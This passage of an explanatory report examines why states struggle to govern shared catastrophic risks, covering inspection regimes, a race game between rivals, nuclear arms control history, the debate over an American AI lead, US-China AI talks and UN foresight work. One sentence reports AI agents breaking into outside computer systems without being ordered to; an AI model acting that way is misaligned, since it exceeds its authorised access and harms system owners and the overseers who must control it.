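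If the talks succeed in December, the report would recommend one mechanism for scientific advice and another for helping poorer members. It would also set out what future talks on verification might cover, but it would not produce inspectors. On the last day of the August session, Leonardo Bencini, an Italian ambassador, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

Consensus among about 190 members is much harder to reach than agreement among the Security Council's five permanent members. Even if each of the 190 had only an independent 1% chance of blocking a proposal, at least one would block it 85% of the time. Most governments give way when no one else objects, but a state that is willing to object alone can still block the proposal.

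### What states have allowed inspectors to do

Governments do sometimes let outsiders examine their affairs, as they have in civil aviation. The 1944 Chicago Convention recognises each state's complete sovereignty over its airspace, yet the 193 members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, have accepted regular audits of how well they supervise their airlines.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began voluntary, confidential safety audits of countries in 1996 and made them compulsory in 1999. Its auditors examine a country's aviation laws and how it trains inspectors, licenses airlines and investigates accidents. ICAO publishes results and warns other governments if it finds a serious danger. It can't ground an aircraft, but other states can refuse to let a country's airlines land. The United States had begun assessing foreign regulators for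 this purpose in 1992.

This pressure can be effective, as it was in Thailand after a 2015 audit found serious faults in how the country certified airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and ICAO published a warning. The Thai government replaced its regulator and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. The pressure has worked less well on Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register without the owners' agreement, and ICAO issued a warning about that too. Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines, which could still fly at home and to friendly countries.

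Chemical weapons inspections intrude further, because they reach military sites and private factories. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their stocks and relevant plants, which OPCW inspectors visit. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The organisation's executive council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

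States accepted this in return for assurance about their rivals and continued access to trade, since the convention restricts sales of certain chemicals to countries outside it. They also kept some protection for secrets. The inspected state may cover equipment or remove sensitive papers, as long as it tries to answer the inspectors' concerns another way. The United States went further in a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

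The Chemical Weapons Convention has held fairly well. The OPCW has verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, ending with the American one in 2023, and no state has ever left. But no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, the convention's most intrusive power. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept an undeclared programme, and its forces used sarin again in 2017. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the UN team that had been identifying those responsible. Because the OPCW's members don't need consensus, they were able to give it that task in 2018 by a vote of 82 to 24. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

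| Arrangement | Who may inspect | What a member gains | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Nobody without an invitation | Warning of outbreaks elsewhere | No penalty |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody, unless the Security Council orders an investigation | A shared ban and a promise of scientific exchange | A permanent member can veto any action |
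| Aviation safety audits | ICAO auditors | Access to foreign airports | Other states can restrict its airlines |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW inspectors | Assurance about rivals and trade in controlled chemicals | Other members can vote to suspend its rights |

Sovereignty therefore doesn't rule out intrusive governance. States have accepted it where membership brings something they want and other members can take that away. Under the health regulations, a country that honestly reports an outbreak can face a travel ban, and one that reports badly still receives warnings about outbreaks elsewhere. The pathogen annex could improve these incentives by offering vaccines in return for samples. It would not solve the problem of inspection in biology, because inspectors still wouldn't know which of ten thousand laboratories to visit, however large the reward for membership.

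### Consent as a safeguard

The right to refuse is most valuable to states with little other bargaining power. A great power can protect its interests with money or force, but Indonesia's main leverage over flu vaccines was its ability to withhold its virus samples. If the WHO had been able to seize them, Indonesia would probably not have got a vaccine agreement. Small states also do better in a body where every state has a vote than in separate deals with a large donor, as long as the body can't give their resources to someone else.

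Governments have good reasons to be wary of inspectors as well. News emerged in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A small state that lets inspectors in can't easily tell whom else they work for. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host protect unrelated secrets. Such rules make inspections less thorough, but they also make it possible for a cautious government to agree to be inspected.

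But governments give the consent, and their interests can differ from those of the people at risk. On 3 January 2020 the police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease and later died of it. Secrecy endangered the city's residents first and then people abroad, and neither group had consented to it. A state can appeal to consent much more convincingly when it refuses to give up its resources than when it hides a danger to its neighbours.

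Consensus rules let a state block an agreement among others, a power it doesn't need in order to stay out of the agreement itself. In the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, at least 50 countries wanted a timetable for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were expected to oppose them, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Governments frustrated by a similar deadlock over landmines left the UN process and wrote the 1997 Ottawa Convention themselves. Some delegates at the biological weapons talks have begun to ask whether they would also do better in a different forum.

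This way around the veto works best when the willing countries can provide most of the benefit themselves. A group of states could pool vaccines or share data without waiting for others, but the states that stay out of a weapons ban may be the ones that matter most. The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention, although WGCU notes that it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stocks. Members can also leave, and Burkhalter (2026), in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, mentions that several countries have recently withdrawn from the convention. They include Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia and decided after the invasion of Ukraine that they might need the mines.

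## Why do rival powers fail to act on shared threats, and when do they succeed?

Most weapons, unlike mines laid on a country's own side of the border, can be used for attack as well as defence. A government that buys them for its own protection can't prove its intentions, so a rival may arm in response, and both may end up less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. For example, American missile interceptors may exist only to protect American cities, but officials in Moscow and Beijing have to consider that the United States could strike first and use them against whatever missiles survived. Russia and China have built weapons that are harder to intercept, which worries Washington in turn.

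Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes the second condition hard to meet, since a model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a hacker exploit them.

Rivals also care about relative gains, meaning who gets more out of a deal. An American government might refuse an agreement that would make the United States 5% stronger and China 10% stronger, because China could later use its extra strength against the United States. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that this fear prevents much cooperation. Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the fear weakens as the number of states grows, which would make it the greatest obstacle between two dominant powers. Even then it doesn't always prevent cooperation, since the United States traded heavily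 with China for decades while China was catching up.

### A race between two states

Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to race for a powerful but dangerous technology or hold back. A state that races alone gets 10, because it ends up dominant. If both hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each gets 4, since they spend heavily and neither gets ahead. A state that holds back while the other races gets 0. But if either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both states with −20 instead of the payoffs above. At p = 5%, racing alone yields 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 on average.

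| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if no catastrophe | Average payoff at p = 5% | Average payoff at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Hold back | 10 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Hold back | Hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Race | Race | 4 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | −1 | −4 |

At 5%, the two powers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing earns 8.5 instead of 6 against a rival that holds back, and 2.8 instead of −1 against one that races. So both race and get 2.8 each, less than half of the 6 each would get if both held back.

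At p = 20%, a state does best by holding back if its rival holds back (6 against 4) and by racing if its rival races (−0.8 against −4). Neither state now wants to cheat on a partner it trusts, so the obstacle is a lack of trust. This is the case whenever p is above 13.3%, the level at which racing alone is worth exactly 6. Below that level, each state is tempted to race even if it expects the other to hold back.

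The more dangerous the race seems, the less a state needs to trust its rival before holding back. At p = 20%, it should hold back only if it is at least 62% sure that its rival will do the same, but at p = 50% it needs to be only 15% sure.

Verification helps most when distrust is the obstacle, because a state that can see its rival holding back has no reason to race. When temptation is the obstacle, verification helps only if the state can respond to what it sees. Suppose that at p = 5% a state that discovers a secret race can join in early enough to deny its rival the advantage. Cheating then no longer benefits the rival once the chance of discovery exceeds 44%. Imperfect inspections can therefore deter cheating, provided they detect it early enough for the other state to respond.

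Both states also have to believe in the danger. If one puts the probability of disaster (p) at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will race, and the second, knowing this, will race too, even though it expects to end up worse off. A scientific assessment that both governments accept could therefore help even if it creates no rules.

States find it harder to agree when they care about relative gains. Suppose that at p = 20% each state subtracts a fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. Once that fraction exceeds one fifth, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Different payoffs would change all these thresholds, and real governments choose repeatedly, face several rivals and can only roughly guess the probabilities. The distinction between temptation and distrust is still useful for analysing actual negotiations.

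### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. That January the UN General Assembly, in its first resolution, set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons while keeping the technology for peaceful use.

The American proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, led its technical advisers. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer influenced them most. The advisers doubted that inspectors could police a world in which many states ran their own nuclear plants. The same uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have had to judge what a plant's managers intended.

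The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed to avoid this problem by having an international Atomic Development Authority own or manage every dangerous facility, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Governments and companies could carry out only safer work, such as research with small reactors, under its licence. An inspector who found a national uranium mine would then have proof of a violation, whatever the mine's purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would alert the others, which would have plants on their own territory and time to react. The report proposed no punishments and left open when the United States would give up its bombs.

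President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal to the UN, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but added swift and certain punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Acheson thought the veto clause did more harm than good. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a voting rule would make little difference to that decision.

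The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June by proposing the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing weapons within three months of its entry into force. Controls would come afterwards, and the veto would stay.

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own research while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Each government asked the other to take the first risk, and neither did much to reassure the other during the talks. On 1 July the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, and in August Truman signed a law that barred Americans from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain,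 which had helped to develop the bomb.

At the end of December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to send a report based on the American plan to the Security Council. The Soviet Union could veto the plan there, and the talks went on without result until the commission suspended its work in 1948. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

The order of steps would have been a serious obstacle even if both governments had wanted to avoid an arms race, and it is doubtful that both did. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he seems never to have seriously considered international control. Truman was at most half convinced of it, and in July 1946 he warned Baruch against giving up the American bomb before it was certain that nobody else could arm. If Stalin mainly wanted to get the bomb and Truman mainly wanted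 to keep it, better inspections and a fairer timetable would have failed too. A more generous American offer would at least have tested Stalin's intentions, at some risk to the United States if he had accepted in bad faith.

### Sears's ten cases

Nathan Sears, who proposed the idea of existential security, asked in a 2023 doctoral thesis why great powers so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. He examined ten attempts at macrosecuritisation, each made on behalf of humanity. Four concerned nuclear weapons: international control of atomic energy, proliferation, nuclear winter, and the recent campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons. The others concerned biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI.

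Sears found at least partial success on proliferation, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the ozone hole. He argues that the other efforts failed because the great powers could not agree that the threat to humanity should come before their other concerns. In each failure, the view that a technology or process threatened everyone and required mutual restraint competed with the view that a rival state threatened the nation and required strength. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both came to regard falling behind in atomic weapons as a greater danger than the weapons themselves.

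Sears counts an attempt at macrosecuritisation as a failure if states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger, so it is true by definition that failed macrosecuritisation leaves humanity in danger. Evidence could contradict his narrower claim that talk of national survival causes the weak response. Ten histories can support that claim, but they can't easily rule out the reverse. Leaders may talk about national survival because the rivalry is already too intense for cooperation, in which case using different language would change little.

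The successes also differ from one another. The ban on biological weapons is one of them, although the Soviet Union secretly broke it for two decades. The ozone treaty did not require any great power to weaken its armed forces, so there was little national security argument against it.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer a different explanation, based on how people think about time. They think the system of sovereign states depends on the modern assumption that the future is open-ended. That assumption conflicts with any claim that humanity may soon end, so policymakers tend to "eternalize" such dangers, treating them as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this tendency in the debates on atomic energy in the 1940s and on climate change between 1987 and 1992. Their account plausibly explains how people got used to nuclear weapons, but it is less useful for predicting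 which dangers rivals will manage to reduce, because the assumption about time is the same in every case.

### How nuclear weapons became locked in

*Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, a 2026 article in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. The first part of the explanation is a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, governments can still control it but don't know how much harm it will do. By the time they know, armies, industries and alliances depend on it. In 1946 politicians and scientists disagreed about whether the bomb endangered humanity. Forty years later few people doubted it, but the world had about 70,000 warheads and the United States had promised to defend dozens of allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

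Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but that a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of failure is 1% a year. A president who serves four years then has a 96% chance of leaving office before deterrence fails, but the chance of at least one failure over a century is 63%. The people alive today enjoy most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. Each generation can make the same calculation and pass the weapons on to the next.

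Voters don't seem to reason so coldly. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues found in 1986 that Americans saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about. This is a version of the neglect of rare disasters that Wiener describes, except that some people benefit from leaving the danger in place.

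The article suggests that the same thing could happen with sulphate particles sprayed into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Governments might rely on the spraying and keep burning fossil fuels, and temperatures would rise very quickly if a war or pandemic interrupted the spraying. The argument is more tentative for AI. It applies if each new generation of systems brings large profits and a small added risk, so that stopping never looks worthwhile in any one year. It would not apply if a single breakthrough could make AI safe for good.

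Lock-in has been only partial. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s, to about 12,000. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. But none of the five powers that had the bomb by 1964 has given it up, and the remaining warheads could still cause a nuclear winter and the famine that would follow.

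### When enemies have cooperated

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against several shared dangers, including smallpox, while preparing for war with each other. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, persuaded the World Health Assembly to take up smallpox eradication in 1958. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the WHO's intensified campaign from 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

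Vaccinating a village in India against smallpox gave neither superpower an advantage over the other, so relative gains hardly mattered. Countries also had little to gain by cheating, because one that neglected its own campaign would have kept the disease. Eradication succeeded even though the Soviet Union was producing smallpox virus as a weapon in the same years. It did not require trust in the Soviet government's wider intentions, and it did nothing to restrain them.

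In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout from tests was contaminating milk around the world, and in October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. The two countries had been discussing a complete ban, but the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In July 1963, in less than two weeks of talks that included Britain, they agreed to leave out underground tests and ban the others, which each side could detect with its own instruments. The treaty reduced fallout but did not end the arms race, because both countries went on testing underground. China and France refused to sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until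 1980.

The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. President Kennedy had feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep the bomb away from West Germany. Both stood to lose if more countries got the bomb, and neither had to disarm or fall behind the other to stop them. The heaviest obligations fell on states without nuclear weapons, which promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. There are nine nuclear-armed states today, partly because of the treaty and partly because American protection gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb.

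The agreements had different demands and different ways of checking compliance:

| Agreement | What the superpowers had to give up | How each could check the other |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | Control of their own nuclear programmes | International ownership and inspectors in both countries |
| Smallpox eradication, 1958–80 | Money and vaccine, but no weapons | Little need to, since neither could gain by cheating |
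| Test ban, 1963 | Tests outside the ground | Its own instruments, from a distance |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Freedom to give others nuclear weapons | Intelligence, plus inspections in states without the bomb |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed strategic warheads above 1,550 each | Satellites, exchanges of data and on-site inspections |

The early successes either did not affect the military balance or kept other states out of the competition. But rivals have sometimes limited even the weapons they value most. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of missiles under inspection, and New START, between the United States and Russia, capped the most powerful weapons on each side. By then each country had so many warheads that it could give some up without becoming defenceless, which was not true of the Soviet Union in 1946.

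That cooperation has since broken down. The United States left the intermediate-range treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023. New START expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). China, which was never a party, has been expanding its much smaller arsenal and has long argued that the two largest nuclear powers should cut theirs first.

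On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, declared that nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no plans for arms-control talks. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply. The three rivals evidently saw some value in a joint public statement, but it does not remove any warheads or restore inspections.

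### The argument for a national lead in AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. He argued that whoever had it first could gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed country. He therefore wanted the American government to take charge of development, guard the systems against Chinese spies and stay ahead.

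Aschenbrenner argued for an American lead partly on safety grounds. If the United States were only a month or two ahead, it would have to rush through the most dangerous period. With a lead of a year or two, it could pause for perhaps six months to make its systems safe. He was optimistic that researchers could solve the safety problem in that time. He also wanted an eventual deal with China, but only once it was clear that America would win.

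Aschenbrenner hoped that a country with a comfortable lead could reduce the chance of catastrophe. In the game, cutting that chance from 20% to 5% would make racing alone worth 8.5 instead of 4. But only one country can be two years ahead. If Chinese leaders accept the same argument, they have every reason to speed up, and the American margin for safety may disappear.

Gideon Futerman, a researcher on existential risk, replied in 2024, drawing on Sears's thesis. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity", and objected that it presents China as the main threat and AI itself as a secondary one. He argued that such an account helps create the race it claims to describe, because once officials believe that national survival depends on winning, they see a pause or a joint international project as surrender. He doubted that such a government would use a lead to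 slow down. The Manhattan Project, which began out of fear of a German bomb, continued after it became clear that Germany had none. Around 1960, American politicians worried about a "missile gap" that turned out to favour the United States.

The game gives some support to Futerman's argument. Suppose a state comes to believe, with no change in the technology or the rival, that losing the race would be as bad as the catastrophe itself. Holding back while the rival races is then worth −20 instead of 0. At p = 20%, the state would need to be 91% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, up from 62%.

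Futerman also warned that if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a nuclear power about to lose the race might attack before its rival built it. If building such systems costs as much as Aschenbrenner predicted, few countries could attempt it, which should make a pause easier to agree on and monitor.

These are good reasons to examine a pause, which Aschenbrenner dismissed in a few words, but they don't show that China would agree to one or keep to it. Critics of Futerman's reply asked why appeals to humanity should succeed with AI when, by Sears's own account, they had so often failed. Aschenbrenner may be right that a rival would exploit American restraint, and Futerman may be right that preparing for this makes it more likely. Which risk matters more depends largely on what Chinese leaders believe about the danger, and neither essay gives much evidence of that.

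### The American and Chinese talks on AI

By 2026 the US and Chinese governments were treating AI as both a contest and a shared danger. They had held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks resumed in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led them.

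After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are nearly identical, except that the Americans use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

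A warning channel could help one power convince another that an AI system's intrusion was not a deliberate attack. In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into outside computer systems without anyone ordering them to. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would persuade the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was unintended. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963 for a related reason, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. A warning channel doesn't require either side to slow down, so it can work even between states that are racing.

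Progress since September has been slow. In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the countries "are establishing" the channel, which suggests it was not yet working. The Straits Times article also quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who would sit at each end of the channel. A stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion and a market crash would concern different officials.

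The clearest result of the Shenzhen meeting on AI was an understanding about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's later statement that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in none of the written statements from the talks. Xi's remarks, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from Chinese state media, were more general, calling for AI to "remain under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would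 monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult because an observer can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

The competition continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent sees no contradiction and says that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, takes a similar position on the wider military balance. In The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), he describes the aim as "strategic stability" but insists on a "favorable balance of power" in the region, which, unlike stability, the two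 rivals can't both have.

The US and Chinese governments also disagree about where AI should be governed. China's foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China wants the UN to be the main channel. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". For now, the two governments agree only on talking to each other.

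A second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), but there appears to be no public account of whether it took place. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Three days before the planned date, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Such exchanges could matter more than the channel in the long run. If American and Chinese experts ran the same tests and saw the same dangerous behaviour, their governments might come to similar views of the risk. The race game suggests that neither will hold back until they do. The two sides would have to run these tests without revealing how to build a stronger model, and each government might suspect the other of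 exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down.

Military hotlines between the United States and China have a discouraging record. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended one in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the countries agreed to restore it, but they have used it little. China has tended to stop answering when tension is high, which is when a crisis line is most useful. Their military officials met in Washington and Shanghai in November 2026 to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters at sea. They are still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which has been slowed by differences within the American government.

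## What has the UN built to anticipate catastrophes?

UN officials can study a danger and publish their findings without a great power's approval, whereas Washington and Beijing have to agree on terms before they can warn each other. Article 99 of the UN Charter also lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace. António Guterres invoked it in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. But before he can warn of a catastrophe, a Secretary-General needs someone to tell him how likely it is and how it compares with other dangers.

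Until recently hardly anyone at the UN made such comparisons. Boyd and Wilson, the New Zealand researchers who examined national risk assessments, also searched the UN's digital library and reported the results in a 2020 article in *Risk Analysis*. They found 97 mentions of existential risks, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. Other hazards and existential risk as a general category hardly appeared.

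A count of mentions is a rough measure, because a WHO manual on influenza may do a lot for human survival without using the phrase, and diplomats had been discussing nuclear war since 1946. Still, the count suggests that the UN left most of these dangers to specialised agencies and rarely considered them together. Boyd and Wilson wanted member states to set up forums to identify existential risks and coordinate work to reduce them.

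### From Our Common Agenda to the Pact for the Future

COVID-19 gave Guterres an occasion to propose something similar in *Our Common Agenda*, a long list of reforms he published in September 2021. He wanted a Futures Lab to help governments and UN agencies think about the long term, a report on global risks every five years, and an "emergency platform" for the next worldwide crisis. He also proposed a declaration on the interests of future generations and a special envoy to speak for them. Member states took up these ideas at the Summit of the Future in New York, where they adopted the Pact for the Future on 22 September 2024.

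The emergency platform was the most ambitious of the proposals. In a policy brief of March 2023, Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene one whenever a "complex global shock" struck. Most importantly, he would not need a new vote each time. His examples of shocks included a pandemic, the release of a biological agent, a huge cyber attack and a major event in outer space. He would consult governments, then bring together states, UN agencies, development banks and companies and press them for specific commitments. The platform would have no power over governments and would close when the crisis ended.

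Member states did not agree to this. In Action 54 of the Pact, they promised a stronger international response to complex global shocks, but the adopted text does not mention emergency platforms. They asked the Secretary-General to consider better approaches "within existing authorities" and in consultation with them. The text also states that an armed conflict is not in itself a complex global shock, although its effects might be.

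The loss of the emergency platform may matter less than it seems, because a Secretary-General can call people together without special permission. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Guterres formed a crisis group on food, energy and finance. That July the UN and Turkey brokered a deal that let Ukraine export grain through the Black Sea. Ships carried nearly 33 million tonnes before Russia ended the arrangement a year later. An emergency platform might have got governments negotiating sooner, but it could not have stopped Russia from leaving the deal.

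Some governments objected even to the weaker text. Just before the Assembly adopted the Pact, Russia and six allies proposed an amendment stating that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, a rule the Charter already contains. The Assembly refused to consider the amendment, by 143 votes to seven with 15 abstentions, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. The Pact is a resolution, so it is not legally binding.

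In the Declaration on Future Generations, an annex to the Pact, governments promise to take account of people who do not yet exist and to make more use of science and foresight when they plan. The General Assembly will hold a high-level meeting on future generations in its session that begins in September 2028. The declaration only takes note of the plan for a special envoy, which left Guterres to decide whether to fill the post and how to pay for it. Any envoy could advise and persuade but not block a decision.

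The Futures Lab began work in 2023. It trains UN staff and officials in foresight, which means thinking through several possible futures instead of predicting one. The Pact opens with a warning about "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". That is a change from the silence that Boyd and Wilson found, but the Pact assigns nobody to assess those risks as a whole. A second annex, on digital technology, did lead to a scientific panel on one of them, AI.

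### Disaster reduction and the Sendai Framework

The UN's oldest system for anticipating catastrophes deals with disasters. Its Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, based in Geneva, helps governments carry out the Sendai Framework, a voluntary agreement that states reached in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015. The framework runs until 2030. It covers both rare and frequent disasters, and includes technological and biological hazards as well as natural ones, so most global catastrophes fall within its scope.

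The framework has seven targets. Four concern losses: deaths, the number of people affected, economic damage, and damage to hospitals, schools and other essential services. The other three concern national strategies, aid to poorer countries, and access to early warnings. The office collects figures from governments and publishes a global assessment every few years, but it can't penalise a government that reports nothing or misses a target.

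This has worked fairly well for ordinary disasters. Excluding COVID-19, disasters killed about 0.8 people per 100,000 a year in 2014–2023, half the rate of 2005–2014. By 2024, 108 countries reported having some form of early warning system for several hazards, about twice as many as in 2015.

Excluding COVID-19 leaves out seven million official deaths. Spread over the same decade, they come to about nine per 100,000 people a year, more than ten times the toll of all the other disasters combined. Targets based on past losses also can't show whether a rare disaster is becoming more likely. If the yearly chance of nuclear war doubled tomorrow, none of the four figures would change until a war happened.

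The office has begun to look at this problem. In 2023 it published Stauffer and colleagues' study of the ten hazards that might escalate into a worldwide catastrophe. Their list could help governments decide which hazards to plan for over a longer period or with a worse scenario than usual. But the study is only advisory and did not change the framework's targets. Governments will need a successor to the framework after 2030, and negotiating it would be a good time to add a target that measures preparation for the rare cases.

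### The UN's first Global Risk Report

The United Nations based its first *Global Risk Report* on a survey from February to May 2024. The UN told respondents in the questionnaire that the report would appear before the Summit of the Future, but it came out in July 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Governments therefore negotiated the summit's Pact for the Future without the report.

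A planning unit in Guterres's office ran the project, with help from the Futures Lab, the disaster office and universities in Singapore and Denver. Five governments paid for it. The team began by identifying over 100 risks in more than 40 existing reports. Researchers at the University of Denver used published studies to estimate how likely each risk was to occur by 2050 and how much damage it would do. The team then shortened the list and consulted specialists from across the UN, and the Secretary-General's senior committee approved a final list of 28.

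The UN received 1,786 replies to its online survey and kept 1,111 of them, from 136 countries. Only 83 came from representatives of member states. Most of the rest came from risk specialists, academics and non-governmental organisations.

Respondents rated each risk on two scales from 1 to 7, one for how likely it was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and one for how severe its effects would be. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. It does not spell out the formula, but it must have multiplied the ratings, because the scores run from 23.4 to 37.2 and two ratings can add up to at most 14. Failure to act on climate change came first, followed by large-scale pollution (36.0) and false information (35.4). Weapons of mass destruction came 16th (31.1) and AI and other new technologies 17th (31.0). Events in space, such as solar storms and asteroid impacts, came last.

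Each respondent also received five of the 28 risks at random and rated how well international institutions could identify them, make them less likely and limit the damage. The average of these three ratings is the preparedness score. Institutions scored 4.7 out of 7 for identification and 4.1 for each of the other two abilities. Their overall score was 4.3, slightly above the middle of the scale, which does not fit well with Guterres's statement in the preface that the world is "dangerously unprepared". Scores for individual risks ranged only from 3.6, for events in space, to 4.8, for climate change.

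By comparing importance with preparedness, the UN identified 11 "global vulnerabilities":

| Group | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Political | False information |
| Technological | Cybersecurity breakdown; harm from AI and other new technologies; concentration of power through technology |
| Societal | New pandemic; biological risks; mass movement of people |
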